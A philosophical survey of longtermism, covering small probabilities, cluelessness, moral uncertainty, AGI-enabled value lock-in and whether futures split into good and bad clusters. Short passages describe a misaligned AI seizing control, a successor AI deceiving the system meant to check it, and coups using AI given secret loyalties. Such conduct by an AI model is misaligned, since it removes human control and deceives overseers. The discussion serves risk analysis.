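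In *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future*, Kosonen (2023) argues that discounting small probabilities does not undermine longtermism. Tarsney makes a related point in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, which Southan summarises. Someone working on extinction risk usually shifts a little probability between two outcomes that each already had a fair chance. If a grant lowers the risk from 2 per cent to 1.9998 per cent, neither survival nor catastrophe is improbable enough to ignore, so the change would count in full under tail discounting.

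Together, 500 donors who each gave $10 million would cut the risk by a tenth of a percentage point. But if each donor applied the threshold only to the difference their own grant makes, as a sceptic might suggest, they would all ignore their own effect and none would give.

The chance of a very long future is a separate matter. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a critique of Thorstad, quotes Beckstead's view that it would be overconfident to think humanity is very likely or very unlikely to last a billion years. Someone who agrees can use Bostrom's estimate of 10¹⁶ lives on Earth without relying on tiny probabilities, though perhaps not his estimate of 10⁵² emulated lives.

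### Not knowing what an action will do

All these calculations assume that the grant lowers the risk. Cluelessness means not knowing whether an action's overall effects are good or bad. Greaves (2016) treats some cases of it as harmless. For example, a driver who stops for a pedestrian may change when somebody conceives a child, and therefore who is alive in a thousand years. The driver can ignore these effects because there is no reason to expect them to be good rather than bad.

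The troubling cases have real reasons on both sides and no good way to weigh them. Saving children with bed nets affects population, economic growth and the environment, and each of these effects could help or harm later generations. Work on AI safety has the same problem, because research that makes AI systems more reliable might prevent a catastrophe or encourage companies to deploy dangerous systems sooner.

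Suppose a project will either lower or raise extinction risk by one in a million, and the evidence supports any probability between 40 and 60 per cent that the risk will fall. The project's expected effect then ranges from raising the risk by two in ten million to lowering it by the same amount. If the future would hold 10¹⁶ lives, the project might lose two billion lives in expectation or save two billion. A larger future would increase both figures without making the choice easier. In *Maximal Cluelessness*, Mogensen raises the worry that, when evidence is this imprecise and the stakes this high, almost any option may be permissible, even for someone who cares only about doing the most good.

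This problem is more serious for strong longtermism than fanaticism is, because ignoring tiny probabilities does not solve it. It is less damaging where the evidence mostly points one way. For example, an asteroid detector could conceivably do harm, but the case that it helps is much stronger.

### Tarsney's epistemic challenge

Tarsney, in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, sets imprecision aside by assuming that the evidence supports exact probabilities. He asks whether, as we look further ahead, the importance of the future grows faster than our ability to influence it predictably shrinks. There are good reasons to be pessimistic about that ability, since experts often forecast politics and economics badly, and forecasts get worse the further they reach. Societies may also be chaotic, so that immeasurably small differences today have large effects later. But we can't measure how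 fast accuracy falls over very long periods, because nobody has a set of forecasts reaching more than a century ahead.

Tarsney concentrates on attempts to put the world into a better state that lasts. Their value depends on how much better that state is, how much an action can raise its probability, how long it would last, and how long the worse state would have lasted otherwise. A new constitutional right might do little for the far future if a later government repeals it, or if people would have won it twenty years later anyway.

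His models allow for this by letting the expected difference fade over time. In simplified form, suppose some outside event has a chance r each year of wiping out the difference. If humanity stays on Earth and the difference is worth v each year it lasts, its expected total is about v/r, much as in Thorstad's model of constant risk. That is 100 years' worth if r is 1 per cent, and 10,000 years' worth if r is 0.01 per cent. If humanity spreads through space, the value at stake each year grows roughly with the cube of time and the total is proportional to 1/r⁴, so the total becomes ten thousand times larger when r is ten times smaller.

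Tarsney concludes that the case for longtermism looks robust for someone happy to maximise expected value whatever the probabilities, and that uncertainty about the models strengthens it. But he also finds that, on some plausible views about the world, the case rests on minuscule probabilities of astronomical payoffs. The simplified model shows why. If r is 1 per cent, 6/r⁴ is 6 × 10⁸, and if r is one in a million, it is 6 × 10²⁴. Someone who thought there was only a one in a trillion chance that r was one in a million would still get nearly all of the expected value from that possibility. So doubts about how long effects last can bring fanaticism back into the argument, even when the chance of preventing a catastrophe is fairly large.

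Extinction is the clearest exception to the claim that effects fade, because nobody has to maintain it. A repealed law can be reinstated, but nobody would be left to reverse extinction, and only another intelligent species could take humanity's place. We therefore know that the loss would last, but not how long humanity would survive if it avoided extinction, so Thorstad's argument about recurring risk matters here too. Some defenders of maxipok go further and argue that the effects of everything except existential risk reduction will fade. *Beyond Existential Risk* replies that values, institutions or shares of resources might be locked in this century, in which case extinction would not be the only lasting outcome.

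### Moral doubt and option value

The moral views in the previous section disagree about how bad extinction would be, and knowing that it is permanent does not settle the disagreement. One response is to average their valuations, weighting each view by its probability. Suppose someone gives the total view a 10 per cent probability and a simple person-affecting view 90 per cent. Bostrom's cut of 10⁻⁸ in extinction risk is worth a hundred million lives on the total view and 80 on the person-affecting view. The weighted average is just over ten million lives, and nearly all of it comes from a view they think is probably false.

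Beckstead and Thomas prove, more generally, that any credence in a reckless theory makes a person's own preferences reckless under two conditions. The person must treat moral uncertainty with the same expected-utility rules as uncertainty about facts, and must always prefer an option that is at least as good on every theory they take seriously and better on one. Beckstead and Thomas regard this result as a possible objection to treating moral uncertainty this way. An alternative is to act on whichever theory seems most likely, but then someone who is 51 per cent sure of a person-affecting view would ignore the total view.

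Averaging across moral theories can also count against survival. Rozendal (2019) points out in *Uncertainty About the Expected Moral Value of the Long-Term Future* that views giving suffering more weight than happiness have unlimited stakes, as the total view does. A large future that looks wonderful on the total view may look terrible on one of these views.

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom argues that our present ideas about what is valuable may be badly confused, so we should preserve and if possible improve humanity's ability to recognise value and steer towards it. This option-value argument seems to avoid having to decide now what is valuable. Survivors could later decide that the pessimists were right, whereas after extinction nobody would be left to discover that they were wrong.

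Suppose extinction is worth 0 and a long future has an even chance of being worth 100 or −100. If survivors cannot improve a bad future, survival is worth 0 on average. If they would always recognise a bad future and raise its value to 0, survival is worth 50. If they would succeed only with probability q, it is worth 50q, or 5 when q is 10 per cent. If the chance of a bad future is 60 per cent, survival is worth 60q − 20, which is positive only when q is above one in three.

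So the argument depends on q, and there are reasons to think q would be low in the futures where it matters. People who investigate moral questions carefully and act on the answers will probably make a fairly good future anyway. A future is more likely to be terrible if those in charge never reflect on such questions or don't care what they find. Others may see the mistake but be unable to correct it, perhaps because a dictator has the only powerful AI systems or settlers have spread beyond anyone's control. Rozendal concludes that the option value of preventing extinction is "neither clearly positive, nor big".

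That may be too pessimistic. Survivors could make a bad future less bad, rather than having to choose between extinction and carrying on as before, and they might discover considerations nobody has thought of yet. But Bostrom's reason for preserving humanity is also a reason to preserve its freedom to change its mind. A measure that made extinction slightly less likely by giving one government permanent control of the world could reduce the option value it was meant to protect.

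## How values or rulers could become permanent

Unlike extinction, a dictatorship lasts only while something prevents people from overthrowing, reforming or abandoning it. To have a 90 per cent chance of lasting a million years, its chance of collapsing each year could be no more than about one in ten million. No human government has come close to that, so anyone who worries about lock-in has to explain what would be different in future.

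Human extinction may not leave our part of the universe permanently empty. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill estimates a better-than-even chance that another species would eventually rebuild civilisation if humans died out but most other mammals survived. If none did, he thinks there is about an even chance that aliens would settle the region. If both chances were exactly half, the region would stay empty only a quarter of the time. Preventing human extinction would then be worth about 75 per cent less than if extinction left the region empty for good, assuming the newcomers' civilisation were as good as ours. These are guesses, since nobody knows how often intelligence evolves. But if they are roughly right, much of the long-run effect of preventing extinction is on who lives here and how, and lock-in is important because it affects the same things.

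### Why earlier regimes ended

Rulers have often tried to make their values permanent, and a few destroyed the alternatives. Pope Innocent III's crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France, killed about 200,000 of them between 1209 and 1229, and the sect had disappeared from Europe by 1350.

Attempts to make values or rulers permanent have usually failed. Stalin's successors denounced him within three years of his death. Mary I of England burned Protestants and ordered everyone to attend Catholic Mass, and a few years later Elizabeth I outlawed the Mass and executed Catholics. A Vietnamese invasion removed the Khmer Rouge from power in Cambodia after less than four years. Beliefs can also change without a new ruler or an invasion, as when some communist officials in Eastern Europe stopped believing in the system they ran. Rulers also depend on other people to enforce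 their orders. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) points out that even totalitarian states need human beings to staff their security forces, and those people can refuse to shoot.

### Storing an aim and enforcing it

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022) that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all the intellectual work people do, could remove most of these causes of decay. They say a feature of the world becomes locked in at a certain time if an observer would be notably uncertain about its long-run fate before then and much less uncertain afterwards. A locked-in feature can still change. For example, if either the United States or China came to dominate the world after superintelligence arrived, its government might change many times, but the long-run future might still depend on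 which country had become dominant.

One argument that values could become permanent starts with how AI systems are stored. A written constitution preserves its authors' words but not how they would have applied them to cases they never imagined. An AI system is a file of numbers, so an exact copy also preserves how it would respond to new questions. An institution can correct errors by comparing several copies. Suppose it keeps five, and each digit has an independent one in a million chance of being wrong in each copy when they are compared. If the institution always goes with the majority, it gets a digit wrong only when at least three copies have that digit wrong, which has a probability of about 10 × (10⁻⁶)³, or one in 10¹⁷. Comparing copies can't correct a mistake in the original, because every copy would contain it.

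The founders must first get their aims into the system. That requires solving the alignment problem, which many people fear nobody will do in time. Finnveden and colleagues expect that enough time and effort would solve it, though they claim only that lock-in is feasible, not that it is likely. Someone can consistently fear that the first powerful systems will be misaligned and expect that whoever is in charge later, human or AI, will learn to build reliable ones.

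An AI that governs for centuries must also learn, and its aims may change as it does. The institution could guard against this by reloading the original system and asking it to check its successors. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the American constitution, instead of relying on the Supreme Court. But an original system that knows nothing of the last ten thousand years may misunderstand what it is judging, or fail to notice that a much cleverer successor is deceiving it.

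AI systems and robots could then enforce the constitution as soldiers, police, judges and officials. All of them would be built to obey it and to stop anyone from building armed machines that do not. None of them would die, retire or develop moral doubts. But machines built to the same design share the same flaws, so a single successful hack might make every robot in the country change sides at once, which a human army rarely does.

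The last step is protection from outsiders. Finnveden and colleagues think an AGI-based institution could pursue its agenda for at least millions of years, and perhaps trillions, if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set it up and gave it the means to defend itself. Schliesser (2022), in *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*, finds it utopian to expect the great powers to agree to this, especially under the strain of climate change. Agreement on that scale is unlikely, as he says, but conquest could produce the same result. The Forethought essay also describes two routes that need neither conquest nor such broad agreement. One country could entrench its own constitution at home and later become dominant, or simply keep its share of power. Two rival countries could also sign a treaty enforced by AI systems on both sides, if each could inspect the other's systems well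 enough to trust them.

Even then, a hostile alien civilisation, a fault common to all the copies, or eventually a lack of usable energy could end the arrangement. It might also end if the institution's founders had included an expiry date or a way to amend its aims.

### From ten years in power to a million

MacAskill accepts this argument and adds other ways in which values could last.

| Development | How it could keep values in place | What has to be true |
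|---|---|---|
| Immortality | Leaders stay in power indefinitely, as digital minds or in bodies that do not age | They do not change their own minds |
| Designed successors | Rulers choose the preferences of new AI systems, and perhaps of children, so that nobody wants to rebel | Designers can foresee how those preferences will work out in new conditions |
| Self-modification | People make their own faith or party loyalty unshakeable | The people who do this hold power for a very long time |
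| Technological maturity | No new invention upsets the balance of power, and better forecasting prevents blunders | Important discoveries run out while the same values are still in charge |
| Concentration of power | A world ruler faces no foreign competitor | The regime does not split from within |

MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind in the 1950s and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Stalin may be a poor example, because he trusted hardly anyone and his copies might soon have started purging one another. Designed successors seem a more serious worry, since a dictator would not need to spy on subjects who were designed to admire him sincerely. The same technology could also freeze moral opinion in a democracy. If moral progress happens partly because each generation is free to reject its parents' views, parents who could choose their children's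 views might end it without intending to.

Rulers would not need all these technologies at the start. A government that was secure for ten years could use that time to secure itself for another twenty, then use those twenty to secure the next forty. MacAskill calls this reaching "lock-in escape velocity". How well it works depends on whether the risk of failure falls at each stage. If each stage has a 90 per cent chance of success, a regime needs seventeen successes in a row to last a million years, and its chance of that is about 17 per cent. If the chance of failure starts at 10 per cent and halves at every stage, the regime has about an 81 per cent chance of lasting for as long as the pattern continues. Nobody has any evidence about which assumption is closer to the truth.

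Settling space could make the distribution of power permanent even if nobody ruled everything. If star systems are defence-dominant, meaning much easier to hold than to take, whoever gets them first can keep them. If the first to arrive could claim ownership, the groups that were strongest when settlement began would hold nearly everything from then on. An auction would favour whoever was richest at the time. Later sales and gifts could change the distribution, but it would still depend heavily on the starting point. The race might also begin early, because MacAskill estimates that minutes or hours of the Sun's total output would be enough to send small spacecraft, at close to the speed of light, to every star system in the Milky Way and to other galaxies.

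There is a reasonable case that space is defence-dominant, meaning that a star system is easier to defend than to attack. The defender can draw on a whole star's energy, while an attacker has to bring its forces across light-years. But an object moving at nearly the speed of light arrives only just behind the light that would give warning of it, and an attacker might send a persuasive message or a computer virus instead of a fleet. Castles and trenches gave defenders an advantage only until somebody invented a way round them. MacAskill's argument is conditional on star systems being defence-dominant, and he does not try to prove that they are.

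Overall, he estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future will shrink by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or disempowerment by AI. In plainer terms, he thinks about a third of the uncertainty about how well things turn out may be resolved within the lifetimes of people alive today. This is a personal estimate, and someone who doubts that AI will transform technology within decades should put the figure much lower.

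### How it could begin

A misaligned AI that seized control could use every method above. It would also face the alignment problem, since it would need to make its successors share its goals, but it might be better than people at solving it. Forethought concludes that an AI that killed or disempowered humanity would probably build a civilisation of its own. This is a problem for anyone who thinks only extinction has lasting effects, because calling that outcome worse in the long run requires comparing two inhabited futures, not an inhabited one with an empty one. Someone who thinks such comparisons are hopeless can still object to the killing, but has no long-term reason to prevent an AI takeover in particular.

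People could also use obedient AI to seize power. A would-be dictator has always needed thousands of others to go along with a coup. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) considers how a small group might manage without them, for example by replacing officials and soldiers with AI systems loyal to one leader, or by giving secret loyalties to systems that a government has already bought. This would require the plotters to control much better AI than anyone else has, or the armed forces to automate before anyone checks whom the machines obey. Independent inspectors and rival developers could make both less likely. MacAskill expects the results of a successful coup to be especially bad, because a global dictator is more likely than most people to be sadistic, narcissistic or psychopathic, and would never have to listen to an opposing argument.

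Kulveit and colleagues describe how humans could lose control without a coup or a treacherous machine. They think economies, cultures and states serve people as well as they do partly because people can vote, boycott and strike, but more because these institutions cannot work without human participation. Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the American economy, and when they wrote, payments for labour had stayed at around 60 per cent of it for over a century. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, which has given them a reason to educate their citizens and offer them political rights. States funded by oil instead tend to be less answerable to their people.

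If AI systems do most of the work, governments could live on taxes from AI profits in much the same way. A company that insists on human decisions would lose business to one that doesn't, and a country that slows down to protect its workers could fall behind its rivals. Remedies may move the problem elsewhere. If a government taxed AI companies and paid everyone a generous income, people would no longer go hungry, but they would depend on a state that no longer needed their work or taxes.

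Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever but have little say in what the economy produces or what the government does. In absolute disempowerment, they cannot even obtain necessities, because AI systems outbid them for land and energy. Absolute disempowerment could lead to extinction. Relative disempowerment might fall under Bostrom's category of flawed realisation, depending on what the AI systems do with the resources.

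Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises accounts of this kind for including only the feedback that makes matters worse. In his view, they show a society sliding towards catastrophe with no meaningful opposition, although people react to new technology according to what they think it means for them, organise against it and sometimes win. He expects real histories to branch, reverse or jump, and the mere anticipation of very powerful AI to cause serious conflict.

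The possibility of resistance is a good objection to treating the slide as inevitable, but Kulveit and colleagues answer that resistance gets harder as the process goes on. A strike is useless against an employer who does not need workers, and a state with AI surveillance might break up a protest before it starts. The outcome therefore depends heavily on whether people act while their labour and cooperation still matter. Conflict would not necessarily prevent lock-in either, since the winner might make further conflict impossible.

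Values could also narrow through ordinary use of AI. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which institutions shape users, users shape AI systems, and those systems shape the institutions. The population can settle on a consensus that is worse for most or all of its subgroups, and this feedback loop may make that consensus harder to escape than one person's fixed opinions. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) raises the related concern that systems allocating resources might keep applying the values originally specified for them long after moral understanding has moved on. Neither paper gives a reason to expect these effects to last for millions of years. But fixed values in ordinary institutions could influence the people who later decide on something more permanent.

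Early laws about digital minds might have a lasting influence. If every digital person had a vote and could copy themselves, whoever could afford the most computers might win every election. If digital minds had no rights and did nearly all the work, their owners would have a strong interest in keeping things that way, and could design workers who agreed with them. Hurried rules for claiming other star systems could also create owners powerful enough to block any revision.

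### Reasons to doubt that anything would last

Economists have studied whether events from centuries ago still affect people today. Nathan Nunn and Leonard Wantchekon found in 2011 that Africans whose ancestors had suffered most from the slave trade were less trusting than others. This literature has had serious problems. *Persistence and Historical Evidence* examines two prominent papers that trace the rise of the Nazi Party to deep-rooted culture and social capital, and finds econometric and historical errors that undermine them. Voth (2020), in *Persistence*, agrees that researchers often credit the wrong cause, or try many analyses and report the ones that work, but concludes that persistence is real. He is not neutral, since he has written persistence studies himself. Sevilla (2021), in *Persistence – A critical review*, reviewed seven of the best-known papers, including the one on trust,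 and found moderate evidence of lasting causal effects.

Some effects last for centuries, which counts against the claim that all effects fade quickly. Nobody knows how many others have faded, because researchers tend to look for the ones that survived. We can also learn very little from this evidence about millions of years, or about institutions staffed by machines. Voth recommends more work on the conditions in which persistence breaks down, which would be more useful here than more examples of effects that lasted.

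Economist Robin Hanson's *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* makes the best general case against permanence. Hanson notes that firms, clubs, cities and nations can all outlive their members, yet their values often change a great deal. Software does not age, but people keep changing it and it still decays. Bacteria were long thought to be immortal, yet they still compete fiercely. He concludes that immortality would not give a ruler stable values or control of the world. To get both, MacAskill has to assume that one power pulls far ahead of everyone else, as in stories about an AI that improves itself extremely fast, which Hanson doubts. He adds that even a power that ruled Earth would probably meet expanding alien civilisations in about a billion years.

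Some of these comparisons are weaker than they look. Firms and nations change partly because new people join them, and an institution staffed by copies of one system would not change for that reason. Software decays largely because the machines and programs around it change, and a world ruler could control those as well. Even if aliens eventually ended a regime, it would have lasted a billion years by then. But Hanson is right that immortality alone is not enough to make a regime permanent. In a later essay, MacAskill tries to explain how rulers could also control their successors, prevent rebellion and avoid surprises. Whether one group will get far enough ahead to do so remains in dispute.

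New knowledge could also change an AI's aim without anyone tampering with it. Suppose a constitution tells an AI to protect every citizen, and people later learn to copy, merge and pause minds. The AI must decide whether two copies are one citizen or two, and whether pausing someone is a kind of killing. Reloading the original AI does not settle this, because it has to learn the new facts before it can answer, and its answer may depend on how somebody explains them. The institution could teach several copies of the AI in different ways and compare their answers. More importantly, Finnveden and colleagues require only that the range of likely outcomes gets much smaller for lock-in to occur. A theocracy whose AI judges argue forever about the status of copied minds could still ensure that people are never free to leave the faith.

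Even a very stable regime may also eventually fall through bad luck. Suppose a free world has a 1 per cent chance per century of falling under a dictatorship, and a dictatorship has a 0.1 per cent chance per century of collapsing. In the very long run, dictators will be in charge about 91 per cent of the time, whichever state the world starts in. Starting free rather than under a dictatorship then adds about 91 centuries of freedom in total, which is a lot but not astronomical. If both chances were a thousand times smaller, it would add about 91,000 centuries. Lock-in can therefore matter enormously without being permanent, but only if both kinds of change are extremely rare. Even if dictatorships never ended, preventing one would gain only a few centuries of freedom if another were bound to arise a few centuries later.

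### Lock-in worth having

Most of these examples are frightening, and Schliesser thinks history should put people off the whole project. He notes that conquest produced most of MacAskill's own cases of long-lasting values, and that China's Hundred Schools of Thought, the period of open debate MacAskill admires, took place when the country was divided among warring states. He therefore thinks anyone who wants moral views to stay diverse should look for institutions that prevent empire, a subject he accuses MacAskill of neglecting. He also doesn't think technology must make values more uniform, since writing led to a great many new ideas.

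But few people would want every question to stay open forever. It would be good to lock in a ban on slavery or torture, or a treaty that reliably prevented nuclear war. MacAskill suggests that the framers of the American constitution may have achieved something similar. If the United States developed superintelligence first and built liberal principles into the institutions that followed, eighteenth-century ideas could help to shape the very long-run future. Binding promises can also do harm. MacAskill and Moorhouse observe in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that AI might let a country commit itself irrevocably to retaliate against an attack with weapons of mass destruction, even if retaliation would hurt the country itself. Such a threat might deter every attack, but it could also turn a single mistake into a catastrophe.

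Lasting safety also seems to require some lock-in. Thorstad's objection to the time of perils was that later generations would have to stay as careful as the first. An institution that kept them careful for a million years would itself be locked in, so anyone who wants extinction risk to stay near zero cannot consistently oppose every permanent arrangement.

*On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023) quotes a passage in which MacAskill prefers to remove the risk of value lock-in altogether, and to push for open-minded and exploratory values if some lock-in is unavoidable. In an interview with Wiblin recorded in February 2026, he argued against aiming for any particular utopia, because locking in today's best guesses could also lock in errors that nobody can yet see. He also thought that a coalition of democracies building superintelligence would be safer than any single actor doing so.

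MacAskill admits the paradox that people might have to lock in some institutions, such as free speech and limits on the power of any one country, to prevent a more thorough lock-in later. If everything is left to competition, the world may end up with the values of whoever is best at conquest. Hanson replies that a body strong enough to hold back every nation and enforce centuries of reflection is the most likely source of a bad lock-in, and he faults MacAskill for not considering this. Expiry dates, divided powers and a right to leave would reduce the danger, but they would also make it easier for an ambitious faction to undo the protections.

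## Whether the future is close to all or nothing

In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi argue against maxipok using the example of a hypothetical world government. They suppose that advanced bioweapons have given small terrorist groups the means to kill everyone on Earth, and that there is a 1 per cent risk that one of them does so this century. A world government would cut that risk to zero, but it would also lock in more authoritarian control and reduce cultural and moral diversity, which would make civilisation 5 per cent less valuable at every later time.

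Maxipok favours the government, because a 5 per cent loss is far too small to be an existential catastrophe. To show what this leaves out, MacAskill and Assadi split the value of an action into two parts. Let P be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe and K the expected value of the future if humanity avoids it, with catastrophe itself worth 0. The gain from an action x over a baseline b is then

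(Px − Pb)Kb + Px(Kx − Kb).

They call the first part existential impact, which comes from changing the probability of catastrophe. The second part, trajectory impact, comes from changing how good the future is if no catastrophe happens. In the example, b means carrying on without a world government. With Kb set to 1, Kx is 0.95. Pb is 0.99 and Px is 1. The existential impact is +0.01 and the trajectory impact is −0.05, so the government makes the future worse by 0.04 overall.

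This result assumes that the threat lasts only a century. If the same 1 per cent risk recurred for ten centuries, the cumulative risk would be about 9.6 per cent. Preventing that would be worth the permanent 5 per cent loss, provided most of the future's value came later. The example therefore shows only that one cannot judge such a government by the risk of catastrophe alone.

### Why maxipok needs two kinds of future

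Beckstead (2013) had already raised the underlying objection in *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument*. He found it plausible that reducing existential risk matters more than speeding up progress, but pointed out that Bostrom had not compared reducing this risk with making other lasting changes. If Edison had not invented the light bulb, someone else would have done so later, whereas the American constitution could easily have been a different document and is hard to change now that it exists. Preventing extinction is clearly worth more than improving social norms in a way that makes the future a millionth better. But improving norms might be much easier, or fewer people might be working on it.

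In an emailed reply that Beckstead published with his post, Bostrom wrote that the concept of existential risk is more useful the more sharply likely futures divide into very good and very bad ones. If many plausible futures lay in between, people would need "a more complicated calculation". One reason to expect a sharp division, he wrote, is that extinction is close to all or nothing. Another is that many sufficiently good civilisations might approach the best possible course over time. He conceded that global values and coordination might vary more or less continuously, with similarly gradual effects on the long-run outcome. But he warned that weakening a principle can make it more likely to be correct, and that someone who keeps weakening it ends up with only the advice to do what is best.

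MacAskill and Assadi turn Bostrom's remark into a precise claim called Dichotomy. It holds that possible futures fall into two clusters, one with little or no value and one with very high value, and that no action can move an outcome outside them. Under their precise version of maxipok, in the decisions with the highest long-term stakes, an action that is near-best overall must do at least nearly as well on existential impact. For example, any action with 90 per cent of the greatest possible overall impact might need at least 88 per cent of the greatest possible existential impact.

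Dichotomy supports this rule if people can change the probability of catastrophe and if differences in value within each cluster are very small compared with the gap between the clusters. MacAskill and Assadi call these extra assumptions fairly innocuous, but the second has to be very strong. Suppose every good future is worth between 99 and 100. A reform that raised them all from 99 to 99.1 would be worth about as much as cutting the risk of catastrophe by a tenth of a percentage point, and a cut that large would be an extraordinary achievement for one project. For the rule to hold, the good futures must therefore be almost identical in value or very hard to improve.

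If likely futures do not fall into two clusters, maxipok's recommendations also depend on how large a loss counts as an existential catastrophe. Greaves considers two thresholds, a loss of half the future's expected value and a loss of nine-tenths. Suppose a permanent dictatorship would preserve 20 per cent of that value. By the lower threshold, it is an existential catastrophe, and maxipok makes preventing it a priority. By the higher threshold, it is only a trajectory change for the worse and carries no weight in maxipok, although it is just as bad. The choice of threshold makes little difference if hardly any likely futures are worth between 10 and 50 per cent of what was possible.

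### Would good societies end up alike?

Few futures would have intermediate value if any civilisation good enough to achieve 1 per cent of the possible value went on to achieve 90 per cent. MacAskill and Assadi compare this to a planet's gravity, which captures objects that come close enough while others escape. In the most extreme version, nearly all surviving civilisations end up much the same. This could happen because people work out what is morally right and do it, or because cultural evolution pushes every society into one form.

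MacAskill and Assadi reply that a single immortal dictator could prevent this. With no competitors, the dictator would not have to adopt any particular form of society. The dictator might learn what is good and not care, or might avoid moral arguments for fear of being persuaded by them. Even without a dictator, earlier decisions might prevent people from acting on their moral beliefs. If cultural evolution were pushing everyone towards one kind of society, people who understood this could coordinate to stop it.

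A better argument for convergence starts from how people spend money. Most people want things for themselves and also care at least a little about doing good. Each extra dollar they spend on themselves brings less satisfaction than the last, while helping twice as many people may continue to seem about twice as good. Suppose someone's utility is 100 ln(x) + 0.001y, where x is the number of dollars they spend on themselves and y is the number they spend on doing good. They will spend the first $100,000 on themselves and the rest on doing good, so they will give away 90 per cent of a $1 million fortune and 99.99 per cent of a $1 billion fortune. If people eventually own whole star systems, even a weak wish to do good might determine how they use nearly everything they own.

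However, some selfish desires may never level off, such as wanting to live as long as possible or to collect galaxies as others collect stamps. A person who wants to be the richest alive can satisfy that desire by becoming the richest, but if many people have it, they will compete for resources without limit. People may also be wrong about what is good. MacAskill and Assadi imagine them building endless temples to their favoured god. This objection seems the most serious, because the argument from spending shows only that people will pay for what they believe is good.

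A commenter in the EA Forum's discussion of the paper replied that people who are wrong may still converge. If they all want to do whatever is right and they share what they know, their opinions should move closer together even if they never find the truth. This would not work if one person simply wanted to help chickens and another wanted to help cows, since no information would settle their dispute. The reply would also be an awkward defence of maxipok, because if everyone agreed on a mistaken morality, surviving futures might all be alike and worth very little, and preventing extinction would gain very little.

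### A ceiling on value

Good futures could differ greatly and still be about equally valuable if there is a limit to how much value is possible. MacAskill and Assadi describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion people at any one time, all wonderfully happy, free and at peace, with the Earth restored to a natural paradise. Their common-sense intuition is that it would not be worth giving up this utopia for a 0.1 per cent chance of a better future, however good, and a 99.9 per cent chance of painless extinction. If that is right, the utopia already has a sizeable share of all the value there could be.

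One way to model a ceiling is to let the value of the future be tanh(W), where W is total wellbeing in suitable units. This function rises steeply at first and then flattens out just below 1. A total of 0.5 gives 46 per cent of the maximum value, a total of 3 gives 99.5 per cent, and a total of 30 is hardly any better than 3. If nearly every surviving civilisation would get past 3, it would not matter much which one we got.

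But a ceiling on value makes the future close to all or nothing only if it is at the right height. If it is so high that most civilisations end up between 0.5 and 1, their values will range from 46 to 76 per cent of the maximum, and improving them could matter a great deal. If it is so low that the world is already close to it, there is little left to gain from surviving.

Alien civilisations would cause a further problem. Suppose aliens have already brought W to 1, and humanity can add at most 0.001. The curve is almost straight over such a short stretch, so a human future that adds 0.001 is worth almost twice as much as one that adds 0.0005. The ceiling then makes little difference to human decisions. A defender could say that only the wellbeing of humans and their descendants counts towards the ceiling, but it would be odd if a happy life were worth less because other descendants of the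 same ancestors were happy too.

A ceiling on goodness also leaves bad futures spread out, since badness may have no floor.

### If one use of resources is far better than the rest

The third defence puts most futures near zero instead of near the top. MacAskill and Assadi use "valorium" to mean whatever creates the most moral value per unit of resources. If only pleasure and suffering matter, valorium might be the computer hardware that generates the most pleasure per joule. If valorium is vastly better than everything else, a civilisation that does anything other than fill the universe with it achieves almost nothing compared with one that does.

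They propose a test that covers all the ways future people might use resources, weighted by likelihood and assuming humanity does not go extinct soon. The test first finds the efficiency that only the top 0.1 per cent of uses exceed. Ordinary uses have positive value but fall short of 90 per cent of that efficiency. The best uses are at least 90 per cent as efficient as the single best one. The claim holds if ordinary uses are, on average, less than a thousandth as efficient as the best uses.

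This claim is stronger than it looks. Suppose the best use creates 10,000 units of value. If one ordinary use in a hundred creates 1,000 units, the average for ordinary uses is at least 10, and the claim is false. Someone who accepts it must therefore believe both that valorium is extraordinary and that hardly anyone will choose something a tenth as good.

The fact that almost all possible arrangements of matter are worthless does not show that a valuable future is unlikely. As MacAskill and Assadi remark, almost no possible arrangement of matter is a working car, yet General Motors reliably makes cars.

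Most of the evidence discussed concerns how intense human experiences can be. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love. Dostoevsky thought a few seconds of the bliss he felt during his epilepsy might be worth ten years of life. If the bliss lasted five seconds, his claim, taken literally, makes it about 60 million times better per second than ordinary life, though a novelist's description of a seizure is weak evidence for such a figure. In one survey, more than half of respondents said that their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense, but a factor of two is far smaller than a factor of a thousand.

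Psychophysics gives some evidence on the other side. The perceived strength of light, sound and weight rises roughly with the logarithm of the physical stimulus, so each doubling of the stimulus adds about the same amount. Pleasant feelings may follow a similar rule. But the rule might apply only within one kind of experience. For example, holding newborn twins may be less than twice as good as holding one baby, while holding one baby is many times better than eating ice cream.

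MacAskill and Assadi also ask readers to choose between ten years as good as the best experiences of their lives and three days of the best possible experience followed by almost ten years that feel neither good nor bad overall. Ten years is about 1,200 times as long as three days, so the three days would contain more wellbeing if the best possible experience were more than about 1,200 times better than the best that people have now. MacAskill and Assadi think the ten years are better, or at least not clearly worse. They concede that we may lack imagination, and that we did not evolve to be as happy as possible. An animal can lose all its chances of reproducing in a minute but cannot gain nearly as much in that time, which may explain why terrible pain comes more easily to humans than rapture. Other kinds of mind might have joys as intense as our worst pains.

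But some uses of resources might also create vastly more value than others because they support more minds. On Bostrom's 2003 figures, an average star could power 10²⁵ emulated minds but support only about 10 billion biological people. On the total view, running emulations would then be 10¹⁵ times better than supporting biological people, even if the emulated minds were no happier than we are. This seems a stronger argument for the third defence than anything Russell or Dostoevsky wrote. The claim still fails, for the reason given above, if a civilisation is at all likely to run vast numbers of digital minds that are only a tenth as happy as they could be.

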